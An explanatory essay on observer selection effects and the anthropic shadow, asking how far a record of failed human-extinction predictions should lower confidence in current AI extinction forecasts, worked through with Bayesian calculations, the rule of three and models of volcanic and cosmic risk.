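# Observer selection in the record of failed extinction predictions

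## The argument from failed predictions and the survivorship objection

People have been predicting the end of humanity for about two thousand years, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone often cite this record. A common reply is that the record could only contain failures, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to write it down. This reply is based on an observer selection effect, a limit on what anyone can observe that arises because an observer has to exist.

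An extinction prediction is a forecast that all humans will die by some stated or implied date. A tally is a list of past extinction predictions and their outcomes, used to judge a new one. New predictions about AI are usually probabilities. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger leads alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a figure of 10 to 20%, and that he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". If humanity survives to 2036, that will not refute Hubinger's forecast as it would refute a prophecy of certain extinction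 by then. So people who cite the tally against a forecast like his are arguing that the probability is too high.

### The argument

The simplest form of the argument is that people have often predicted the end of humanity and have always been wrong, so those who now predict that AI will cause it are probably wrong too. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post written to help people answer this argument, states it in nearly those words and grants that it has some force as an extrapolation from a historical trend.

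Ryan Briggs set off much of the discussion with his version of the argument in *The AI messiah* (2022). He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Briggs imagined a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years, perhaps in 200. If people have not prepared by then, they will all die, or worse. If they have, they will live in heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thought that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment had this form, and he gave arguments of this form very close to zero weight. He did so mostly because humanity has heard many such claims and all of them so far have been wrong. Surveys of experts would not change his mind much either, at least when the experts belonged to the community making the claim.

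Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, draws on a more secular record. It covers a century of fears about technology: ever deadlier weapons after the First World War, then nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, global warming and now AI. He writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". He thinks people give a predicted apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive, then lose interest without quite admitting that it isn't coming. He leaves out the Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, because they looked forward to a transformed world and technology had no part in it. Briggs's argument relies on such prophecies, so the two men are counting largely different predictions.

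Landau-Taylor's argument is also more careful than the simple one. He says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the trend, and he thinks it possible that industrial technology will destroy civilization some day. Given the record, he asks for a complete case that doesn't skip the hard steps. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, goes further. Citing Wikipedia's list of more than 200 failed dates for the apocalypse, most of them religious, Thelot concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller compares the 10% figure to the confident war prophecies of the last century, quoting H.G. Wells on the approaching end of "everything we call life" and Hans Morgenthau, in 1979, on a third world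 war that nothing could stop. A newspaper column, The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (2025), lists resource scarcity and nuclear winter among the predicted disasters that never came. Nuclear winter is an odd entry, since it was forecast to follow a large nuclear war, and there has not been one.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Everyone in this dispute reasons from past cases to a new one, as a tenant might with a smoke alarm. Suppose the alarm has gone off fifty times, forty-nine times for toast or steam and once for a fire. Those fifty occasions are a reference class, the set of past cases to which we compare a new one. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome, here one fire in fifty, or 2%. When the alarm sounds again, a tenant who knows nothing else should put the chance of a fire at about 2%.

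Now the tenant sees smoke coming from under the door of a room where nobody cooks. Say that this happens in 60% of fires and in 2% of false alarms, a false alarm being a warning with no disaster behind it. These percentages are likelihoods. A likelihood is how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence, and Bayes' rule shifts belief in proportion to it:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood if there is a fire ÷ likelihood if there is none)

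The odds of a fire start at 1 to 49. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 60 to 2, or 30, gives new odds of 30 to 49. That is a probability of about 38%, so the tenant should get up.

The tenant had to choose which alarms to count, and the argument about extinction requires a similar choice. Alarms that go off at three in the morning, with nobody at the stove, might signal real fires much more often, and a tenant who counted only those would start from a higher probability of fire. A reader raised this problem with Briggs, objecting that a class wide enough for every claim of coming upheaval would also include the physicist who said in 1942 that atomic weapons were on the way and the Aztec scout who reported strangers landing on the coast in 1519. Briggs answered that he meant claims of the form that a god-like creature is coming, possibly soon, and will bring heaven to the prepared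 and death to everyone else. He thought this was the natural place to start but accepted that other people would start elsewhere.

Some evidence doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses because it is equally likely under both. A smoke alarm is just as loud for toast as for a fire, so its loudness has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves the odds of a fire the same. The survivorship objection claims that the tally of failed predictions is like the alarm's loudness.

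### The objection

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, first published on the blog Cold Button Issues, raises the objection in a direct reply to Briggs's post. The blogger mentions several more familiar answers, including that modern arguments for doom may be better than old ones, that scientists may be better forecasters than pastors, and that the failure of religious prophecies may have no bearing on secular ones. The blogger prefers to argue that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job," because anyone who looks back over the record must live in a world that did not end, and so sees only the occasions on which the preachers were wrong.

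People who predict extinction might always be wrong, or they might occasionally be right. Under either hypothesis, anyone alive to read the record of their predictions will find only failures. The likelihoods are equal, so by Bayes' rule the record should not change the probability anyone assigns to either hypothesis.

The idea predates the debate about AI. The Cold Button blogger took it from the work of Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on the "anthropic shadow", the range of possible past catastrophes that no present observer could find because they would have prevented that observer's existence. Bostrom had already given a clearer example in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*. The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily on planets like this one, because however rarely it evolves, the beings who ask the question will find themselves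 on a planet where it did. More data of the same kind would not help. If humans could ask every other intelligent species by telepathy whether life had evolved on its planet, all of them would say yes, and humans would learn nothing about how easily life gets started. If the parallel with failed extinction predictions holds, it answers the objection that two hundred failures must be stronger evidence than two.

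For Bostrom, however, the finding that life evolved here is useless for choosing between the hypotheses only if both imply that life would have evolved somewhere. If a hypothesis made life so improbable that it should have appeared nowhere in the cosmos, the existence of anyone to consider it would refute it, or nearly so. Human survival may not meet this condition. If extinction predictions came true often enough, then after two thousand years of them there would very likely be nobody left to tally the failures, so it is not obvious whether the existence of someone to tally them should count as evidence.

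A commenter on the Cold Button post made a related point with a thought experiment. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times next to a blue tile, which may be painted red if heads ever comes up. People whose tile stays blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. Yet their best estimate of the bias, like everyone else's, is still the share of heads they saw, whatever the colour of the tile. The commenter asked why finding oneself alive should be any different from finding that the tile is blue. The blogger answered that a person can see a red tile but nobody can observe being dead. The commenter accepted the difference but could not see why it should change the estimate, and the exchange ended there.

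Philosophers have not settled the general question either. Kotzen notes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most agree one should reason from all one's evidence, including what one knows about how it was collected. They disagree about how to account for that knowledge in the likelihoods. Kotzen's test case is the argument that the constants of physics suit life too well to be due to chance. Critics answer that no one could have observed constants that did not suit life, which is the survivorship objection applied to cosmology instead of history. Kotzen argues that this answer fails.

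Briggs largely conceded the point. He replied that he agreed about anthropic reasoning (reasoning that takes account of the need for observers), though he found it unsettling and "fundamentally unscientific", and that his main claim had been how closely the AI story matches messianic prophecy. That resemblance probably can't stand as an argument by itself. It counts against a claim mainly because messianic prophecies have such a bad record, so the argument still depends on counting failed predictions. The resemblance could still be a sign that people turn to this story whether or not the evidence supports it. Briggs later moved partway towards this view. He remained sceptical of messianic claims about AI, but thought they might show only that people from Christian-influenced cultures fall back on a familiar plot, and he warned against taking this as grounds for complacency.

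### Two different filters

People who make the survivorship objection often treat two claims as one. The first is that no observers would remain after an extinction prediction came true. The second is that people who compile lists of failed predictions leave out the warnings that came true. *Memetic Judo #1* presents the objection under the heading "survivorship bias" and bases it on the point that humanity can go extinct only once. Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all cases. The name fits both claims, which is probably why people confuse them.

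Bostrom's *Primer* distinguishes observation selection effects from biases in how data are gathered. If a net cannot hold fish under six inches, a catch of a hundred larger fish is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. It had taken the addresses for its poll mainly from telephone books and car registries, and many of Roosevelt's poorer supporters had neither a phone nor a car. Both biases come from how the data were gathered. Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for biases that arise because somebody has to be there to have the data in the first place.

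Bostrom also says that ordinary reasoning about samples is enough for a case that seems to need more. Francis Bacon told of a man who was shown a temple picture of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and who asked "where are they painted that were drowned after their vows?" Nobody at the time could see the bottom of the sea, but people on shore could notice that the sailors had not come home.

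The same test separates extinction predictions from the others. If a compiler leaves out a correct warning of plague or war, a reader with a good library can find it and put it back. In the smoke alarm example, if the tenant keeps the log of alarms on the kitchen wall, a serious fire burns the log too, so the surviving logs record only minor incidents. The fire brigade still knows about the serious fires, but after an extinction no one would be left to correct the record. This removal of observers is specific to extinction, whereas omissions by compilers can distort a list of anything, including bankruptcies and bad film reviews. How much compilers leave out is a historical question that someone could research.

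The distinction also limits how far the objection applies to the lists people actually use, because many of the entries on them are not extinction predictions. One of the best known comes from Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, who told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization; both Landau-Taylor and Mueller quote it. Had Baldwin been right, people outside Europe would have survived to record it. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned of mass starvation in the 1970s, which would have left billions alive. These were forecasts of sub-extinction catastrophes, disasters that kill many people or do great harm but leave survivors who can record them. Their failure is therefore ordinary evidence about the forecasters, and the survivorship objection does not apply to it.

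For entries like these, the main concern is how the compiler selected them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that people regularly cite one mistaken scare, most recently an old panic about coffee, as though it settled something about AI. He considers whether they mean that doomsday prophets have a terrible record because the world never ends. He rejects this reading because overpopulation and global cooling were never supposed to kill everyone, and because many prophecies of mass death have come true. To draw any conclusion from the pattern, he says, one would have to show that groundless panics outnumber the dangers that people ignored, and he places this task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

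It is still unclear how far a record that contains only failures should lower anyone's estimate of a new extinction prediction, once we account for the missing observers. A record that could include successes as well as failures, such as one of predicted famines, wars and epidemics, might be a better guide. But people who are good at predicting those events may not be good at predicting extinction.

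## The calculation with and without the selection effect

Suppose fifty extinction predictions have all failed. For simplicity, suppose also that they were independent and that each had the same unknown chance p of coming true. We consider three possible values of p, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and start by treating them as equally likely.

If we ignore the selection effect, the likelihood of the record is the probability that all N predictions fail. For independent predictions that each have probability p of coming true, this is (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, the probability is 0.9 for one prediction, 0.81 for two, and about 0.005 for fifty.

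### One record, two likelihoods

Multiplying each starting belief by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the beliefs add up to 100%, gives these results.

| Possible value of p | Starting belief | Chance of fifty failures, (1 − p)^50 | Belief afterwards | Belief afterwards, taking survival as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 0.951 | 61% | 33% |
| 1% | 33% | 0.605 | 39% | 33% |
| 10% | 33% | 0.005 | 0.3% | 33% |

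Without the selection effect, the record nearly eliminates the 10% hypothesis, because fifty failures are more than a hundred times as probable if p is 1% as if it is 10%. It distinguishes much less between 1% and 0.1%, since fifty failures are unsurprising under either. Before the fifty failures, a reader averaging over the three hypotheses would have given the next prediction of this kind a 3.7% chance of coming true. Afterward, the chance is about 0.5%.

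The last column comes from conditioning on survival, which means taking the existence of present-day observers as given and not as evidence for or against any hypothesis. The likelihood is then the chance that all fifty predictions failed, given that people are alive to check. This equals the chance that all fifty failed and people are alive, divided by the chance that people are alive. In this example nothing else threatens humanity, so people are alive exactly when all fifty failed. Both chances are therefore (1 − p)^50, and the likelihood is 1 for every value of p. Each hypothesis keeps its probability of one third, and the next prediction keeps its 3.7% chance of coming true.

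Both columns use the same record, starting beliefs and rule, so the dispute is only about which likelihood to use. The likelihood (1 − p)^50 is the chance that somebody watching from a safe distance since the beginning would see fifty failures. The likelihood of 1 is the chance that somebody alive today finds fifty failures on looking back. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned in the second way about cosmic disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). The philosopher Teruji Thomas objects, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), that survival is itself evidence about the risk, so anyone who treats it as background knowledge must still let it affect their starting beliefs.

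The choice of calculation affects how much evidence a reader needs to take a new warning seriously. Suppose the fifty-first prediction is that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and a reader at first treats it as one more entry on the list. A reader who started from 0.5% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 23, nearly as strong as the smoke under the tenant's door, to reach the 10% that Hubinger gives as a minimum. A reader who conditioned on survival would start from 3.7% and need a ratio of only about 3.

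Readers can also take part of the record as given and use only the rest as evidence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) does something similar for natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes. If humanity faces a constant rate μ of extinction per year, it survives t years with probability e^(−μt), which corresponds to (1 − p)^N here. In the calculation without the selection effect, 200,000 years of survival are about a million times less probable at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year than at 1 in 100 million.

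They then allowed for the time humans needed to become capable of studying their own past. If that always takes a fixed τ years, humans must have survived those years for anyone to ask the question, so only the years since then count and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ is nearly 200,000 years, the likelihood is close to 1 for every plausible rate. They considered a fixed τ implausible.

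The same adjustment works on the tally. If a reader takes as given only that humanity survived until their own birth, and twenty of the fifty dates have passed since then, the likelihood is (1 − p)^20. That leaves about 6% belief in p = 10%, compared with 0.3% on the full record. The likelihood is 1 for every p only if the reader takes survival up to the present as given.

### What fifty failures can rule out

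Instead of testing three example values of p, we can find the largest p consistent with the record, still without any selection effect. Statisticians often use a threshold of 5%, so we solve (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. This is a 95% upper bound, because if p were any higher, the chance of fifty failures in a row would have been less than 5%.

For large N, p is about 3/N, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For fifty predictions, the rule gives 6%.

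The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done fifty operations without cutting a bile duct has good grounds to think the risk is below 6%, but fifty operations are far too few to show that it is below 1%.

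The tally has the same limit. Fifty failures in a row are strong evidence against extinction predictions coming true 10% of the time, but if they came true 3% of the time, such a run would still happen more than one time in five. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives the number of trials without the event needed for a tighter 95% upper bound as 299 for a bound below 1% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%. The list of more than 200 failed dates that Thelot cites would give a bound of about 1.5%, but only if every entry were an independent prediction of extinction. Readers who condition on survival can't get a bound from a list of any length.

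Treating 6% as an estimate of p would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain why using the example of a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors have given a new one to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye, although nothing suggests that the new one is more dangerous. When Winkler and colleagues used a prior centred on the old dye's record, their 95% bound fell to 0.11%.

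A reader who already has good reason to think extinction predictions almost never come true can likewise end up far below 6%, but most of that confidence will come from the earlier reason. The opposite mistake is to think that at most three of the next fifty predictions can come true. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against extending the rule to counts of future events in this way.

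### When fifty predictions are not really fifty

The 6% bound assumes that the predictions are independent, but people who predict the end of the world read one another. If several preachers take a date from the same interpretation of the same text, they all fail when that interpretation is wrong, and their failures provide roughly as much evidence as one failure.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for sources that each estimate a quantity with some error. When the errors tend to go the same way, a group of sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, often a much smaller number. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.08, fifty sources are worth about ten independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than 12.5. The mathematics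 is somewhat different for yes-or-no predictions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much copying can reduce the effective size of a list.

If the fifty predictions amount to ten independent ones, the 95% upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The rule of three is less accurate for short records and would give 30%. With equal starting belief in the three values of p, the likelihoods are 0.990, 0.904 and 0.349, and the updated beliefs are about 44% for p = 0.1%, 40% for 1% and 16% for 10%. The next prediction then has about a 2% chance of coming true, four times the figure for fifty independent predictions. The starting beliefs also matter more with so little data. Winkler and colleagues found that, after ten clean trials, starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral could put the 95% limit anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

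This matters even if a reader is not sure that the predictions were copies. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied safety-critical software, such as the programs in nuclear plants and self-driving cars, which engineers may run many times without a failure before declaring it reliable. They found that assuming the runs are independent can make engineers too confident, and that in some cases a long failure-free record should eventually lower confidence in the software. This is because a flawed program can also produce such a record if its successes come in long stretches.

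The fifty failed predictions may not have been independent. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that they were, but gives a 10% chance that they all rested on one idea and so would succeed or fail together. In the second case, the chance that all fifty fail is 1 − p, or 0.9 if p is 10%. Weighting the two cases gives p = 10% a likelihood of about 0.095, compared with 0.005 if the predictions were certainly independent. The reader's final probability for p = 10% is then nearly 6% rather than 0.3%. Anyone who relies on the long run of failures therefore needs to be very sure that the predictions were independent.

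The number of informative predictions also shrinks if some entries on the list had no chance of coming true. Suppose forty of the fifty came from prophets who worked out a date by adding up the letters in a king's name, and the other ten came from people with serious reasons for worry. The forty would have failed however good the other ten were, so their failure has a likelihood of 1 and we learn nothing from it about those ten. That leaves ten informative predictions and the same 26% bound as before, this time without any copying. Deciding which entries were hopeless takes judgement, and a reader who wants to believe a new warning may be tempted to throw out too many.

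The predictions on a real list had different chances of coming true. In *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability of independent Bernoulli trials*, Bancal and Sekatski (2022) derived bounds on the average chance of success across independent trials with unequal chances. When no trial succeeds, their upper bound is the same as when all the chances are equal. After fifty failures, the average is below about 6% at 95% confidence, but any single prediction could have had a much higher chance of coming true. If forty-nine had no chance and one had a 90% chance, all fifty would still fail one time in ten.

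The bound that applies to a new prediction depends on which entries it resembles. If the AI warning is a typical entry on the list, the 6% average applies, and Hinton's 10 to 20% looks too high without strong further evidence. If it belongs with the ten serious predictions, the bound is 26%, which is consistent with his estimate. If the danger is unlike anything on the list, both figures may be irrelevant. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own result. They write that humanity's long history sets no limit on the risk from newer dangers such as nuclear weapons, which our distant ancestors never faced.

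## The case for discounting the record: the anthropic shadow

The argument for conditioning on survival comes from research on asteroids and volcanoes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the Earth's past does not show how often the worst disasters of this kind happen.

### A model with one eruption

Their argument starts from a deliberately simple model of a single possible disaster in a fixed period of the past. Their example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and, according to one disputed hypothesis, reduced humanity to about a thousand people. P is the chance that such a disaster happens during the period, and Q is the chance that humans survive it. If it doesn't happen, the model assumes that humans are certain to survive.

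People can therefore exist today in two ways. Either there was no disaster, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humans came through it, which has probability P × Q. The chance that anyone is here at all is the sum, 1 − P + PQ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the disaster happened, given that we exist, is the share of this sum that comes from surviving it:

chance of a past disaster, given that we exist = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

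Ćirković and colleagues set P, the probability of a Toba-scale eruption during a million years of human evolution, at 0.5, and Q, the probability that humans survive it, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. People on the 550 inhabited planets would therefore find an eruption in the geological record on only 50, or 1 in 11, although the true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2.

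The paper measures the gap with an "overconfidence parameter", which is P divided by the chance of a past disaster given that we exist. This simplifies to (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q. In the example this is 0.55 ÷ 0.1, or 5.5, so the paper concludes that the real probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times what we would first estimate.

The size of the gap depends mostly on how deadly the disaster is. These are the results when P stays at 0.5:

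| Chance of surviving the disaster (Q) | Chance of a past disaster, given that we exist | Overconfidence parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0 | 0% | infinite |

Rarer disasters give a larger gap for the same Q. If P is 1% and Q is 0.1, the parameter is 9.9, close to its upper limit of 1 ÷ Q, which is 10 here.

The calculation gives what survivors will find for a known P, but a geologist knows what is in the rocks and wants to estimate P. It isn't obvious that she should multiply her estimate by 5.5, and Thomas denies that she should.

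A second model in the same paper gives some support to this doubt. It has N occasions on which a disaster could happen, each with chance α, and each disaster kills everyone with chance β. The probability that people exist and find k disasters in their past is

(number of ways to choose k occasions from N) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

Summing this over every possible k gives (1 − αβ)^N, which is the (1 − p)^N from the calculation about failed predictions, with p equal to αβ, the chance that a given occasion ends in extinction. If k is 0, the factor containing β is 1, so a history without disasters doesn't change beliefs about how deadly disasters are. The part of the formula that contains α is the one a statistician would use to estimate the bias of a coin. If all values of α and β are equally likely at the start, as the paper assumes, people who find two disasters in four occasions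 should put α at about a half. They need no upward correction because this formula counts their existence as evidence, along with the disasters.

### Disasters that leave nobody

If Q is 0, the disaster kills everyone, and PQ is 0 whatever P is. Every surviving observer on every planet therefore finds a past without such a disaster, whether its chance was one in a thousand or nine in ten. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity, and every extinction prediction is a forecast of such an event.

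*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) described this as an asymmetry between past and future. A large catastrophe could happen in the future, but nobody should expect to find traces of one in the recent past. The past we can inspect is therefore safer, on average, than the future may be.

The effect also depends on when a disaster happened. The asteroid or comet that struck about 65 million years ago was 10 to 20 kilometres across, and our ancestors had time to evolve afterwards. If a 100-kilometre object had struck within the last million years, nobody would be here to find its crater. The anthropic shadow covers such events, and it includes smaller disasters the more recent they are. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the size of known craters against their age and pointed out that large young ones are missing. This is weak evidence for the shadow, because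 impacts that large are so rare that their recent absence would be unsurprising anyway.

They thought that some of these risks could still be estimated. The bias affects hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from records on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces it. Astronomers can count near-Earth asteroids directly and estimate the danger from exploding stars by watching other galaxies. Someone who knew the Earth's whole history but no astronomy could not say how likely a black hole was to destroy the planet tomorrow, but a survey of nearby stars would give a fairly good answer.

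The paper's main target was a 1983 argument about particle accelerators by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. They had considered whether an accelerator could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. They thought it could not, because cosmic rays have been producing more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues replied that vacuum decay has a Q of 0, so the survival of the Earth and Moon cannot show that it is rare. They accepted that natural collisions far outnumber those in any accelerator people could build, but the argument still needed an estimate of the natural rate of vacuum decay that did not rely on our having survived.

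Some researchers still treat survival as uninformative, but this is hard to do consistently. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which estimates how many civilisations there may be, holds that we cannot meaningfully deduce from life's progress on Earth how probable that progress was. The same passage then takes the fact that no catastrophe since the Cambrian has eradicated life as a sign of resilience, and sets the extinction rate for each stage at 0.1. Inferring resilience in this way relies on the evidence that the paper had just ruled out.

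### What the Earth's age can show

Tegmark and Bostrom had already proposed a way to estimate the natural rate at which cosmic disasters sterilise a region of space. They thought that our own survival could not rule out even a rate of once every 10,000 years. For most of the disasters on their list, they could instead check the survival of objects whose destruction would not have affected us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the last 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars that are more than 10 billion years old. This check doesn't work for vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so nobody can see it destroy something else before it reaches them.

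For vacuum decay they used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising disasters were frequent, most of the observers who ever existed would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had reached their region. The chance that a region lasts for a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time until a disaster. A planet that forms at time t_p and takes a further t_o to produce observers needs its region to last for t_p + t_o. Since

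e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

the time that observers take to evolve drops out of the comparison between planets. This was useful, because nobody knows how long that usually is.

If τ were a billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 60 times as likely to last until it had observers as a planet that formed as late as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this effect with an estimate of when habitable planets formed. They found that observers would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet as late as ours if τ were below 2.5 billion years, and less than a 0.1% chance if it were below 1.1 billion. They concluded that such disasters happen at most about once per billion years. Natural collisions outnumber those in accelerators by at least a thousand to one, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year.

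The method works because observers could have found themselves on a planet that formed early or late, but could not have observed their own extinction. The bound covers only disasters that sterilise a planet permanently and happen regardless of what people do. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly excluded nuclear war and engineered microbes.

### What the age of our species can show

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied a similar test to all natural causes of human extinction together, including any not yet discovered. Before any correction, 200,000 years of survival implied that the annual risk was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowered the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

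They then corrected for the time that a species needs before it can study its own past. They rejected the extreme case, a fixed waiting time. In their simplest model, a species gains the ability through a single chance event, perhaps a mutation that made language possible, which is equally likely every year. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

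The change is so small because, when the risk of extinction is very high, only species that develop quickly survive. If extinction came after a thousand years on average and the lucky step after a million, the few species that reached that step would mostly have done so within about a thousand years. Their scientists would find a short past, so a past as long as our 200,000 years would still be very surprising.

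The selection effect becomes serious only if early observers are almost impossible. If observers appear only after about fifteen separate steps, the track record no longer rules out high risks, but the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought nobody could justify such confidence that early observers are this unlikely. They cited archaeological evidence of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

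They also compared the bound with evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Even a high estimate of the usual extinction rate for mammals, about 1 in 560,000 per year, is well below the bound. So is the rate of mass extinctions in the fossil record, around 18 in 541 million years. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived through the Toba eruption, and most of the great apes show no population collapse at the time. This suggests that the chance of surviving Toba was much higher than the 10% in the 2010 example. If that chance, Q, is 0.9 and P is unchanged, the overconfidence parameter falls from 5.5 to about 1.06.

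Taking survival to the present as given, and making no other correction, treats the tally of failed predictions as if it could only have been compiled now. Yet people could have compiled one after ten failures as easily as after fifty. If each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity would last for about ten predictions on average, so most people who ever read a tally would read a short one. Someone reading a list of fifty failures would then have some reason to doubt the 10% figure, even after allowing for the fact that they had to be alive to read it. This reasoning assumes that readers should regard themselves as typical of everyone who reads such lists, which is contested.

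The bound also limits how likely old predictions of natural extinction were to come true. An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about a 13% chance of extinction over 2,000 years. If fifty such predictions covered separate parts of that period, their average chance of coming true could not have been more than about 0.3%. This figure doesn't depend on the predictions having failed, but it assumes that the risk in those centuries was no higher than the long-run average. It doesn't apply to predictions that human technology will kill everyone.

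### From volcanoes to predictions

Ćirković and colleagues dealt mainly with natural hazards. They listed artificial intelligence and nuclear war among the human-caused risks, but warned that we can seldom learn much about these from statistics of the deep past. Others extended the idea to predictions, including the Cold Button blogger, who moved within a few sentences from the frequency of asteroids to preachers' skill at prediction.

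*We live in the luckiest timeline*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, extends the anthropic shadow argument to close calls. It reproduces lists of 42 nuclear incidents and 57 laboratory leaks and argues that we can learn almost nothing from having survived them, because the world would look the same whether we had been slightly lucky or extremely lucky. A commenter objected that none of these incidents could have killed more than a quarter of humanity, so a worse outcome would have left plenty of survivors to record it. The author replied that a disaster that kills half of humanity still halves the number of people who observe its aftermath.

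That answer is correct, but it yields a much weaker effect. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* tested it by simulating 100,000 worlds and working out what an average inhabitant would conclude from a perfect record of the past. Disasters in these worlds killed anything from 2% of the population to all of it, each with a 1% chance per year. For disasters short of extinction, the record was close to the truth. When the worst disasters also did lasting damage to population growth, average inhabitants underestimated the chance of the most severe survivable ones by about half. The author suspects that the real effect is much larger, based on the number of close calls and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, but the simulation includes neither.

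*Nuclear war anthropics* quotes the podcaster Julia Galef, who would have given many of the Cold War's near misses about a 25% chance of leading to war. Taken together, those estimates made it surprising that no war had happened, so she began to doubt them. The post asks why she did not consider that only people in worlds lucky enough to avoid war are around to be surprised. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that decades without nuclear war give a misleading impression of safety.

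The 2010 model applies here if Q is the share of people who survive. Ten independent near misses, each with a 25% chance of war, leave about a 6% chance of no war. Suppose a war would kill 70% of humanity. Out of 1,000 worlds, 944 would have had a war, and their survivors would equal the population of 283 full worlds. The other 56 worlds would have avoided war and kept all their people. About five in six observers would therefore be living after a nuclear war. Selection does little to explain why we have not had one, and Galef's suspicion that her 25% was too high is the better explanation. A commenter on the post made the same point without the numbers.

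Another commenter in the same discussion argued that, if we take the shadow seriously, a family that has run a shop in Washington since 1946 learns less from the absence of nuclear war than a family in New Zealand does. A war would probably have killed the Washington family. But both families can read the same history books, so it is hard to believe that they should reach different conclusions about the risk.

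The 2010 model is harder to apply to predictions than to eruptions. Eruptions that don't kill everyone leave ash, and geologists can use the smaller ones to estimate how often larger ones happen. A failed prediction usually leaves only a record of what was said, which doesn't show whether the danger was ever close. There is also no equivalent of the asteroid survey, which would be a separate count of how often such predictions come true on other planets.

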